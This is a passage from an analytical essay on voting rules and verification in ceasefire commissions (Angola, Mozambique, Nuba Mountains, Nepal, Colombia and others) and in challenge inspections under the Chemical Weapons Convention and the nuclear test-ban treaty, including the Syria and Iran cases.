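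Early on, the two sides fought over several places, and the government recaptured the town of Lugela. On 2 December 1992 the supervisory commission declared this a clear violation and urged the government to respect the agreement, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*. If the commission followed a strict consensus rule, the government's own delegates presumably accepted that ruling. The Matrix lists no later violations, but the UN Mine Action Service's history of the mission mentions a small number of confirmed illegal detentions, troop movements and occupations of new positions, none of which seriously threatened the peace.

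### Delay without collapse

The consensus rule delayed Mozambique's peace process by a year. Renamo refused to begin assembling its troops until 65% of the UN force had arrived, and the joint commissions stopped work until June 1993. The two sides agreed on a new timetable only in October, during a visit by the UN secretary-general. Demobilisation began in March 1994. By mid-April, 20% of government soldiers and only 3% of Renamo's had gone home, but by late August the process was almost complete.

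Some of this delay was inevitable. UN officials had drafted the military timetable during the talks, and the parties accepted it almost without question. When President Joaquim Chissano later saw a list of everything both sides had promised, he asked whether the diplomats were trying to derail the peace. Cameron Hume, an American observer at the talks, told UNIDIR that the parties had not really understood the details of what they were signing.

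*Strengths and Weaknesses of ONUMOZ* (1996), a Portuguese assessment of the UN mission, finds that the consensus rule made the two parties responsible for the outcome, but also let them seek tactical advantages at every step and hindered the full collection of weapons. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, worked around this by meeting regularly with the foreign governments on the commission and other ambassadors. When he pressed one of the parties, its main donors usually backed him. The UN also administered a trust fund that helped Renamo become a political party, which gave its leaders something to lose by going back to war.

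The UN had intended to prevent a repeat of Angola by disarming both sides before the elections, but failed. The mission collected 189,827 weapons, many in poor condition, and its mandate ended before it could finish verifying them, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*. The elections still went ahead in October 1994. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, pulled out on the eve of the vote, changed his mind, lost and accepted the result. UNIDIR's explanation is that the soldiers on both sides were fed up with fighting and would not have returned to war, armed or not, and that UN officials realised this before either leader did.

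The UN's role was only one of several differences between Mozambique and Angola. The Security Council authorised more than 7,300 troops and observers for Mozambique. The Mozambican government had expected 100 to 300 unarmed observers and lobbied against so large a force, arguing that donors could better spend the money on former soldiers. Renamo had lost South Africa's backing and Soviet aid to the government was ending, while Angola's rivals could pay for a war with oil and diamonds. Malaquias (1998), in *UN Peace Operations In Lusophone Africa*, adds that Angola's agreement left the country's main internal problems unresolved.

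Angola later provided a partial test of an outside chair. Under the Lusaka Protocol of 1994, a UN representative chaired a new joint commission of the government and UNITA, and the UN sent several thousand troops. War resumed in December 1998 and ended only after government soldiers killed Savimbi in 2002. The outside chair was not enough to save a settlement that one party was preparing to abandon.

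Mozambique's peace was also less complete than it looked in 1994. Small Arms Survey's *Secret Stockpiles* describes how Renamo had hidden some of its weapons and how armed conflict broke out again between 2013 and 2015. This conflict was much smaller than the civil war.

### A deciding vote in the Nuba Mountains

Many people from the Nuba Mountains, in what was then central Sudan, had fought for two decades alongside the southern rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement. In January 2002 the government and the movement's Nuba branch signed a local truce at Bürgenstock, Switzerland. The United States, Britain and Norway were then pressing for a wider Sudanese settlement, as de Waal (2024) explains in *Peace Missions in Sudan*.

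*The Nuba Mountains Cease-Fire Agreement* (Sudan Tribune, 2002) created a Joint Military Commission with three members from each side, a neutral chairman and two vice-chairmen. The foreign governments involved appointed the chairman and vice-chairmen after consulting the parties. The commission was to decide by consensus as far as possible, but "in the event of a deadlock the Chairman shall have the deciding vote." The chairman could therefore settle a disagreement alone, whether or not the vice-chairmen also voted.

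The risk of losing the chairman's vote can change how the parties bargain. Under Angola's rule, a party accused of a violation could avoid a finding by refusing to agree to one. In the Nuba Mountains, an accused party had to persuade either the other side or the chairman. A party with a weak case would often do better to accept a mild joint finding than to risk a harsher one from the chairman.

The parties also agreed that a small unit of international monitors would investigate any alleged violation if either of them asked. As under the INF Treaty, a request needed no vote. The deciding vote applied to the commission's own business, including rulings on disputes. The commission also had unusually wide practical powers. It inspected supplies going to both armies, approved flights into the region and authorised troop movements.

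But the truce lasted only six months at a time, and both parties had to agree to renew it. The chairman's tie-breaking vote was strong within each period but much weaker over time, because a side he kept ruling against could end the whole arrangement by refusing to renew.

The truce held. The Sudan Tribune's *Nuba Mountains ceasefire implementation perfect* quotes the chairman, Norwegian brigadier general Jan Erik Wilhelmsen, as saying that the two sides had not clashed since the signing. By then about 150,000 people had gone home. In January 2005, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's Nuba Mountains monitors offer to assist in implementing peace deal*, the commission called the truce a success despite 135 violations, none involving shooting. The commission's staff had reason to present its record well, but a 2003 evaluation summarised by the Conflict Sensitivity Facility also credits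 it with achievements, while criticising its limited capacity, poor logistics and difficulty coordinating with the parties.

The commission had trouble when a party stopped cooperating. In October 2003 a landmine killed eight people at Kauda, in rebel territory, and the rebels blamed the government. The chairman then approved the withdrawal of the government's members from the commission (Sudan Tribune, *Government withdraws from monitoring mission in Sudan*). In April 2004 the commission held the Sudanese army responsible for ten violations since mid-January (Sudan Tribune, *Sudanese army violates ceasefire in Nuba Mountains, monitoring commission halts work*, 2004). It did not need the army's vote to reach a finding against it, but it could not force the army to grant access. It suspended monitoring around Dilling because the army had repeatedly refused to let monitors into the area.

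After a peace agreement ended the wider war, the commission handed its work to a new UN mission in June 2005, according to Xinhua's *UN Mission takes over peacekeeping role in Sudan's Nuba Mountains* (2005). Fighting returned to the mountains in June 2011, shortly before South Sudan became independent. Abdelaziz al-Hilu, who had signed the 2002 truce for the rebels, led them again.

### Nepal and Colombia

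Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels agreed in late 2006 to confine the Maoist fighters to camps and most of the army to barracks. Their Joint Monitoring Coordinating Committee had nine members: a UN chair, and a vice-chair and three others from each side. It normally decided by consensus, but if it deadlocked and the work could not wait, the chair could make the final decision. The UN had no troops but up to 186 arms monitors, who led field teams that included an officer from each army.

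The UN registered 3,475 Maoist weapons and locked them in containers at the camps, and the army locked up the same number of its own. More than 32,000 people registered as Maoist fighters. After interviews, the UN accepted 19,602 and rejected about 4,000 who had been children or had joined too late. Most of the others never came to be interviewed. Even 19,602 may have been much too high. In a recording that leaked in 2009, the Maoist leader Pushpa Kamal Dahal told fighters that the real force had been 7,000 to 8,000 and that the movement had inflated its numbers. The tie-breaking rule did not help, because the two sides had agreed on the criteria and the UN could only test people against them.

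The UN mission left in January 2011 because Nepal's political parties no longer agreed on keeping it, but the peace held. About 1,400 former Maoists joined the national army, and most of the others took cash payments.

Colombia's 2016 mechanism combined observers from the government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla movement, with unarmed observers from a UN mission. Joint teams worked in the zones where the guerrillas gathered, under regional offices and a national headquarters. The UN presided at every level, settled disputes between the other two and wrote the reports. Its power resembled the Nuba chairman's but extended to the local teams, so a dispute over an incident could be resolved without going to the capital.

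By September 2017 the UN had collected 8,994 weapons from about 7,000 guerrillas, and the FARC had become a political party. The UN worked alongside the two parties while also judging their compliance, which caused some embarrassment. After a video showed its observers dancing with guerrillas at a New Year's party, the mission dismissed four staff members. The greater dangers were outside the mechanism's control. Some guerrillas had never accepted the agreement, others took up arms again in 2019, and gunmen have killed hundreds of former fighters who did disarm.

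| Commission | Members | Who investigated | If the parties disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angola, 1991 | government, UNITA | joint groups, helped by the UN | a second commission with the same rule |
| Mozambique, 1992 | government, Renamo, UN chair, foreign states | the UN | no decision |
| Nuba Mountains, 2002 | three from each side, neutral chair, two vice-chairs | international monitors | the chair decided |
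| Nepal, 2006 | four from each side, UN chair | joint teams led by the UN | the chair decided urgent matters |
| Colombia, 2016 | government, FARC, UN | joint teams led by the UN | the UN decided |

The three commissions with a tie-breaker all did reasonably well, but so did Mozambique's, which had none. The more consistent difference is that outsiders led the investigations in all four, whereas in Angola the two armies did. Five cases are too few to establish that this explains the outcomes, particularly since Angola was also where a defeated party had the soldiers and money to keep fighting.

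### Statistical studies of monitoring

Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) is the best-known attempt to measure whether such provisions help. She studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War and estimated how the terms of each agreement affected the risk of renewed war over time. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. The result applies only indirectly to civil wars, in which the parties have to share a country afterwards.

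The Peace Accords Matrix covers 34 comprehensive civil-war peace agreements signed from 1989 to 2012. It sorts their provisions into 51 types and scores how fully the parties carried out each provision every year for up to ten years. *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty, 2017) used the Matrix to study transitional power-sharing, bodies for resolving disputes, and verification. It found that parties carried out more of an agreement when it contained these safeguards.

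The Peace Accords Matrix gives Angola "full implementation" for verification in 1992, the year the country went back to war, because the commissions met regularly and the UN observers did their work. The score is defensible as a measure of whether the parties carried out the verification procedures, but a study that used it to measure success would count one of the worst failures of the period as a good result. The scores also don't distinguish Angola's consensus rule from a chair's deciding vote, so they are little help in judging which voting rule works better.

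Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo have since assembled a much larger collection, the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset. It lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts between 1989 and 2020, including one-sided and purely verbal ones, and notes which had monitoring arrangements. It has enough cases to compare several truces in the same war, which removes some of the differences between countries. But a three-day holiday truce and a final ceasefire serve different purposes, so even if monitored truces lasted longer, monitoring might not be the reason.

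### Do stronger commissions go to easier cases?

All these studies face the problem that parties choose their own agreements. Two sides that sincerely want peace may be readier to admit inspectors, and they are also likelier to keep the peace without them. A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 settlements, 50 easy and 50 hard. Peace lasts in 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and commissions make no difference at all. If 40 of the easy settlements and 10 of the hard ones include a strong commission, peace will last in

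(40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 50 = 72%

of the settlements with a strong commission, and in

(10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 50 = 48%

of the others. A useless commission would appear to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction and make a useful commission look slightly harmful. Suppose strong commissions go to 10 easy settlements and 40 hard ones, and each commission raises the chance of lasting peace by 20 points. Peace then lasts in 68% of the settlements with a commission and 72% of those without. There is some reason to expect this pattern for outside monitors. Fortna later found that in civil wars the UN tends to send peacekeepers to the harder cases, and the UN chose the size of its force in Mozambique in direct response to the failure in Angola.

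Fortna controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, such as whether one side won outright, how many people the war killed and how often the two states had fought before. Her results held, which makes it less likely that joint commissions only accompany easy peace. But no dataset records the most important condition, the parties' private intention to comply. The studies support the modest claim that verification and lasting peace tend to go together, even after allowing for some obvious alternative explanations. They cannot show how much of the effect comes from a commission's voting rule.

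### South Sudan, Lebanon and other recent bodies

For more than a decade, South Sudan's monitors have had wide discretion to investigate. Under the January 2014 ceasefire, they could send a team on the basis of credible information, a complaint from a party or a request from regional envoys, according to the United States Institute of Peace (2019). No party had to approve the visit. Their successors, who monitor the 2018 peace agreement, work under an outside chair, and generals from the signatory parties sit on the technical committee. These monitors counted 407 alleged violations between August 2025 and January 2026, according to The Radio Community's *Peace monitors record 407 ceasefire violations since August 2025*.

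Access is the monitors' main difficulty. Armed men killed at least 27 civilians in Wonduruba in October 2024, and Radio Tamazuj's *Peace monitors 'blocked' from probing Wonduruba killings* reports that the monitors were repeatedly refused access when they tried to investigate. The United Nations reported that by January 2026 South Sudan's power-sharing arrangements had collapsed and military operations were escalating. In August, the chair was still asking the parties for access, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Fragile ceasefire fails to shield civilians, aid workers, CTSAMVM says*.

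In Lebanon, the ceasefire of November 2024 between Israel and the armed movement Hezbollah made an American general chair of a five-member body. The other members were France, the UN peacekeeping force, and the Israeli and Lebanese armies. Hezbollah had no seat. Israel and Lebanon could report violations to the body, but it had no published voting rule for judging them. Both governments kept their right of self-defence, and Israel invoked that right to continue its air strikes, which it said were aimed at stopping Hezbollah from rearming.

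In the first year, the UN force recorded more than 7,500 Israeli violations of Lebanese airspace and almost 2,500 on the ground, and it found about 360 abandoned weapons caches. Both sides added civilian representatives in December 2025, which gave the two governments a direct channel they had lacked. Large-scale fighting resumed in March 2026. The United States, as chair, had enough influence to convene the parties, but it was also Israel's closest ally, and the body could not make a finding that would restrain either side.

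The arrangements for Gaza are harder to compare with these commissions. After the ceasefire of October 2025, the United States opened a coordination centre in southern Israel to monitor the truce and aid deliveries. Hamas had no seat there, so the two warring parties had no joint decisions to make.

Russian and Ukrainian officers staffed a joint centre in eastern Ukraine from 2014 until the Russians left in December 2017. A separate civilian mission from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe continued to monitor the front and recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. Its monitors could report what they saw without a vote, but the organisation's 57 member states had to renew the mission by consensus. Russia refused to renew it after invading Ukraine in 2022, and the mandate ended on 31 March that year.

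## Chemical weapons: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters refuse

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it within twelve hours. By contrast, a single objection was enough to end the monitoring mission in Ukraine. Few arms control rules favour the requesting party so strongly, yet no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

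### From "any time, any place" to a refusal vote

In 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, took a draft treaty on chemical weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The draft proposed inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, according to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*. Other governments were shocked, because even routine American and Soviet inspections of each other's missile sites would not begin for another four years.

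The offer carried little risk for Washington while Moscow seemed certain to reject it. But in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his government would accept mandatory inspections without a right of refusal. American officials were by then reconsidering the same idea in the INF talks. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a milder version that gave the inspected party much more control over access. Several other governments wanted the treaty's council to judge each request before any inspectors left.

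Under the 1992 compromise, the inspected party cannot veto an inspection, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see. The council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use took up much of the negotiators' time and a good part of the treaty's text.

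The 1998 US law for carrying out the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right. Smithson lists the law's exemptions among several ways the United States had weakened a treaty it had done much to create.

### The request and the twelve-hour vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the requesting party sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, at the same time. The request names the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow, as long as the inspected party has it at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The director-general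 checks that the request is complete, helps the requesting party finish it if necessary, and starts preparing a team.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and its discussions may not delay the preparations. Since the inspected party must have at least 12 hours' notice, the Council's deadline always passes before the team can land.

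These grounds put the burden on those who oppose an inspection. The requesting party needs only a "concern", and the treaty sets no standard of evidence for it, as Tucker notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), edited by Thakur and Haru, Masahiko Asada expects the Council to discuss what might be wrong with the request, and considers an inspection almost automatic once a state has asked for one. The treaty also sets no yearly quota for challenge inspections.

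Three quarters of the 41 members is 30.75, so refusing an inspection takes 31 votes. If 11 members don't vote to refuse, at most 30 votes remain and the inspection goes ahead. Neither the requesting party nor the inspected party may vote, but the threshold is still three quarters of all members, so excluding a member has the same effect as a vote for the inspection.

| Parties to the dispute with a Council seat | Members who can vote | Votes needed to refuse | Other members needed to save the inspection |
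| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| one | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

Suppose both parties have seats, 28 members vote to refuse, three vote against refusing and eight are absent. The inspection goes ahead, even though about 90% of the votes cast are for refusal. Absences are quite likely. Tucker's experts noted that many Council members kept their representatives in Brussels and that diplomats might not get instructions from their governments in time.

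The distribution of seats makes refusal even harder. The OPCW gives Africa and Asia nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and its associates, including the United States, ten. One more seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. If no Western member votes to refuse, all 31 other members must do so, which is impossible if one of them is a party to the dispute.

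This also helps governments outside the West. Africa and Asia have 18 seats between them, and half of those would be enough to stop the Council from refusing an inspection of an American site requested by another Council member. States can also make refusal less likely by filing a request together, since each co-sponsor on the Council would lose its vote, leaving fewer members who could vote to refuse. With eleven co-sponsors on the Council, the 31 votes needed for refusal would be impossible to reach.

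### Five days' warning

The inspected party has more influence once the vote is over. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the following limits for a site the inspected party has not declared to the OPCW.

| Latest time | What must have happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours before the team lands | the inspected party knows the location |
| 12 hours after landing | the inspected party starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
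| 24 hours after landing | it has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after landing | it has brought the team to the site's perimeter |
| 108 hours after landing | it has given some access inside the requested perimeter |

A government can therefore take up to 120 hours after the notice to let the first inspector in. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. For the next 24, the only record may be the government's own, a procedure that the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker.

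Once at the perimeter, the team can photograph the exits, search departing trucks on a managed access basis, and take soil and air samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. It may not search people or their private cars. During one practice inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at a shift change, and the inspectors could watch only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums.

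Insisting on a wider perimeter keeps the inspectors farther from the building they want to see and leaves more places inside the perimeter to hide the building's contents.

### What the inspectors get to see

Managed access lets the inspected party limit an inspection in several ways besides covering equipment and clearing desks. It can restrict sample analysis to checking for substances on the treaty's lists, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The country's constitution may also restrict searches of private property. In the United States, for instance, the government needs a warrant if an owner refuses entry. The treaty forbids a government to use these protections to hide a violation, but inspectors have to judge whether it is doing so when they can't see what it has withheld.

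British officials held practice inspections at their own government sites and concluded that no building was too secret for some form of access. At a pilot plant with a valuable new process, for example, one inspector could walk through while the others waited at the entrance. Tucker's workshop had doubts about random selection. In its exercise, set in an invented country, the hosts let the team enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot. If only one room held evidence, the chance of picking it was one in three. If two did, the chance of picking at least one of them was about 57%. Several participants said the inspectors should first have walked past all the rooms with the doors open and then chosen five.

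Chemical analysis had similar limits in 2002. The inspectors' equipment could run with software that hid part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At its strictest setting, the software would report only whether a sample contained a chemical from the most restricted list, without naming it. A new poison on no list would not show up, so the team would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. The OPCW's staff thought a team could analyse about five to seven samples on site, because an inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the hosts agree to extend it.

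A host can also be difficult over small things. Smithson recounts that inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter to an early routine inspection in the United States. American officials would neither lend them the right one nor let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been approved equipment.

### The team, the observer and the verdict

The director-general chooses the team from a list of inspectors designated for this work, and the team should be as small as the task allows. Every name has to be cleared with the member states in advance, so the OPCW could not hire outside experts for a team, or add an interpreter without the same long approval procedure. At a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors knew Spanish but none knew Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what people told them.

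The requesting party may send an observer, who can advise the team and telephone the embassy but sees only what the hosts allow. The inspected party should normally accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal. An observer gives a suspicious government some assurance that the inspectors did their job, but also puts a rival's official on a sensitive site. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer came with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

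Both parties may take part when the Council reviews the inspectors' report. Matters of substance require two thirds of all members, which is 28 votes. A violator with 14 supporters on the Council could therefore block a finding, but it would be far short of the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection. The two-thirds rule also protects a state that makes an abusive request, because the Council needs the same 28 votes to condemn the request afterwards.

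### Practice inspections and no real ones

Some negotiators in 1992 expected three or four inspection requests a year, according to Robert Mathews in the volume edited by Thakur and Haru. In 2002, Tucker's experts thought one or two a year would be healthy. Trapp found in 2019 that no state had invoked the procedure, and more recent disputes have not changed this. In October 2026, Iran was still pursuing its complaints against the United States through requests for clarification.

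By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held practice inspections, some with OPCW staff. One exercise ran from the request through a special session of the Council to the final report. But the early rehearsals used teams of about ten people, and a large site might need 30. In Tucker's scenario, two airlines flew to an invented country each day with ten free seats apiece, so getting 30 inspectors there would have taken two days. The OPCW had no aircraft of its own because its members had judged them too expensive.

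The deterrence formula from the discussion of Dresher's game assumed that somebody would request an inspection, and the disuse shows that this assumption can fail. If a state makes a request with probability r, the chance of catching a cheat is r·s·d, where s is the chance that the request survives the vote and d is the chance that the inspection finds the violation. The Convention's voting rule brings s close to one, but this makes no difference if governments never ask. If d is one third, as in the laboratory with a single guilty room, and a request is certain, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. If a request comes only one time in ten, the penalty must be more than 29 times the gain.

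### Why nobody asks

Fear of finding nothing is probably the most important reason. A violator with five days to prepare is unlikely to leave filled shells in a warehouse, and might prefer to refuse entry and take the blame rather than let inspectors find them. Tucker's experts thought that an inspection would at best find "a whiff of cordite", meaning inconsistencies that suggested a violation without proving it. They wanted governments requesting an inspection to say so in advance. But after years without a request, governments had come to expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation, which made it harder to request one.

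A request can also give away intelligence, because inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, and the Council's papers go to all its member governments and tend to leak. The United States alleged in 2000 that Iran had thousands of tonnes of chemical agent but never requested an inspection, and Tucker suggested that Washington may have been protecting its sources. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that social media has eased this problem, since people in Syria posted thousands of videos of attacks. Those videos are good evidence that somebody used chemical weapons, but they are much less help in choosing a factory to inspect.

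Retaliation is a bigger problem than Greengarden allows. Greengarden expects the Council to reject a spiteful counter-request by Syria as frivolous, but expects an American request to survive because 31 votes to refuse it would be hard to find. Both requests would face the same threshold, and Syria would have needed only nine to eleven members to oppose refusal, abstain or stay away. A government considering a request should therefore expect to be inspected in return.

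States can also raise a suspicion without requesting an inspection. One government can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or it can ask through the Council, which may have experts examine the evidence. Several states have settled their concerns this way. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust these steps before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and its position is stronger. Under the treaty, states "should, whenever possible" consult first, and the negotiators chose those words to replace a stricter "shall". Asking first would also warn a guilty government, which could then start removing evidence.

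The procedure may work without being used. Asada argues that the risk of a short-notice inspection anywhere makes a secret programme harder to hide and may discourage some governments from starting one. Nobody can rule this out, because successful deterrence would leave no evidence. But accusations of cheating continued in the treaty's early years. The United States accused Iran, and Cuba accused the United States of a violation at Guantanamo Bay, yet neither accuser requested an inspection. John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, called challenge inspections an "indispensable tool" in January 2002, but no request followed. Events in Syria were later much stronger evidence that the possibility of an inspection was not enough.

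### Syria: inspection by consent

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention in September.

The Executive Council adopted a programme to carry out the plan on 27 September. It instructed the OPCW's staff to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the director-general considered this unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. Trapp points out that this went well beyond an ordinary challenge inspection, because the Council had no power to stop an inspection under the new procedure. The director-general's judgment replaced the vote of the Council's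 41 member governments. No state ever used this procedure either.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. But the inspectors could confirm only that Syria had given up what it had declared. That year there were new reports of attacks, mostly with chlorine, and doubts about the declaration grew.

The director-general responded by creating two missions, one to investigate the reported attacks and the other to clear up gaps in the declaration. Both depended on agreements with the Syrian government, and the Council endorsed them afterwards. According to Trapp, governments preferred this to the treaty's own procedures because they thought a formal request was too politically risky and feared that a botched first attempt would permanently discredit the procedures. The war made failure more likely, since inspectors could not count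 on reaching a site safely.

Consent got inspectors into Syria, but nobody had agreed in advance on the new missions' powers or standards of proof. These depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept, whereas governments had spent years negotiating the rules for challenge inspections. Both governments could then attack the findings by saying that the missions had not followed proper procedure.

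### Votes on blame

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to establish who was responsible for the attacks. The investigation blamed Syrian government forces for some of them. After that, the Executive Council, which had usually decided by consensus, had to vote.

On 11 November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria and ordered inspections twice a year at two research centres, Barzah and Jamrayah. Twenty-eight members voted in favour, exactly the number required, while China, Iran, Russia and Sudan voted against and nine members abstained. If one supporter had abstained, the decision would have failed. A challenge inspection would have been much harder to block, because even if all four opponents and all nine abstainers had voted to refuse it, they would have been 18 votes short of the 31 needed.

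The inspections the Council ordered were slow. According to Greengarden, the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that a team would come to Barzah ten days later. Syria postponed the visit for security reasons, and the team arrived only on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice, and did not inspect every area. The second round that November found no banned chemicals in its samples and nothing inconsistent with the treaty. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France destroyed the Barzah centre with missiles.

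Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection of it instead. They had the votes. At least twelve Council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, and the United States would have needed only ten of the others if it had been the only party to the dispute with a seat. A challenge inspection would also have shortened the warning from five weeks to five days and put inspectors at the exits. But Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to let them in, and the Council had no means of forcing entry.

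The Council could not agree on a response to the investigation's October 2017 report, which blamed Syria for a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia also used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation. Western governments then took the matter to the conference of all the treaty's members, which can decide by two thirds of those voting. In June 2018 the conference decided by 82 votes to 24 that the OPCW should identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. If the conference had needed two thirds of the 152 states present, as the Council needs two thirds of its members, the proposal would have fallen 20 votes short.

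The new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its voting rights.

Inspection by consent made real progress on the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, because the new government had nothing to hide. OPCW inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have been working to find and destroy chemical weapons that the old government never declared, according to a Reuters report relayed by Al-Ahed News in *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2026).

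### Accusations against Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel launched large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, CNN reported that autumn that US intelligence had detected Iranian plans to attack Washington with radioactive "dirty bombs" and chemical weapons. CNN cited seven unnamed American officials. Al-Manar reported in *Araghchi : Washington met en péril la sécurité mondiale* that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, rejected American claims that Iran was developing chemical or biological weapons and compared them to the false claims made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

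The treaty provides for challenge inspections to test such a charge, and an American request for one would almost certainly survive the vote. Iran is on the Council but could not take part in the decision. If the United States also had a seat, as it did in 2024–25, nine other members could ensure that the inspection went ahead, and the Western group alone has ten seats.

Washington also has familiar reasons not to ask. It would have to reveal some of its evidence, and a team that found nothing would strengthen Iran's comparison with Iraq. Iran has a counter-request half prepared. In October its ambassador to the OPCW, Hadi Farajvand, told the Council that the United States had left Iranian questions about its compliance unanswered for more than two decades, Iran's state broadcaster IRIB reported. Some of the questions concerned American work on incapacitating chemicals. Farajvand said Iran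 would use every means necessary to hold Washington to account.

The war has created further difficulties. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the OPCW's director-general that the attacks had damaged several declared chemical plants that the organisation inspects, according to Mehr News' *Iran world's biggest victim of chemical weapons*. Inspectors might find it hard to establish what had been at a bombed site, and Iran could reasonably ask who would guarantee the inspectors' safety.

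Inspectors might also lack the money to go. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for 2026, Reuters reported, and the OPCW was short about a quarter of its €83 million budget. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it might have to suspend operations in December. The treaty lets a government ask, before it files a request, whether the OPCW can act on it immediately, and the answer might be no for the first time.

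## Nuclear tests: an inspection needs thirty votes out of fifty-one

Diplomats in Geneva completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, three years after governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many had worked on that convention too, but they reversed its voting rule. A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so any 22 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

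### Why the negotiators wanted a vote first

Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) recounts that some veterans of the chemical weapons talks wanted to reinforce the precedents they had set there, while others wanted to renegotiate them. The United States pressed for quick access because some evidence of a nuclear test soon disappears. Aftershocks fade, and xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. China, India, Israel and Pakistan saw inspections as a last resort. Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona.

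Johnson describes the following positions in 1995 and early 1996.

| Government | Rule it proposed or supported |
| --- | --- |
| United States | a quick decision, with approval by no more than a simple majority |
| Russia | approval by two thirds, within seven days of the request |
| China | approval by two thirds for each of two phases |
| Israel | approval by two thirds, after ten days of compulsory consultation |
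| India, Pakistan | approval by two thirds or three quarters, after compulsory consultation |
| Iran | for the first phase, a refusal vote of three quarters |

Iran's proposal used the same threshold as the chemical treaty, but only for requests that relied on the test ban treaty's own monitoring network. This network was to have 321 stations to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactivity. The United States wanted to allow information from governments' national technical means as well, and pointed out that international inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. China and Pakistan objected that false American intelligence had already harmed them. The final text allows such information if a state gathers it in line with international law, a condition that negotiators understood to exclude spying.

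In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed approval by a simple majority, or 26 votes. The Americans said they could accept that. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, wanted two thirds, or 34 votes, and warned that China would not sign without a change. The two governments settled on 30, halfway between. China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council, much as the Soviet Union had feared being outvoted on atomic control in 1946.

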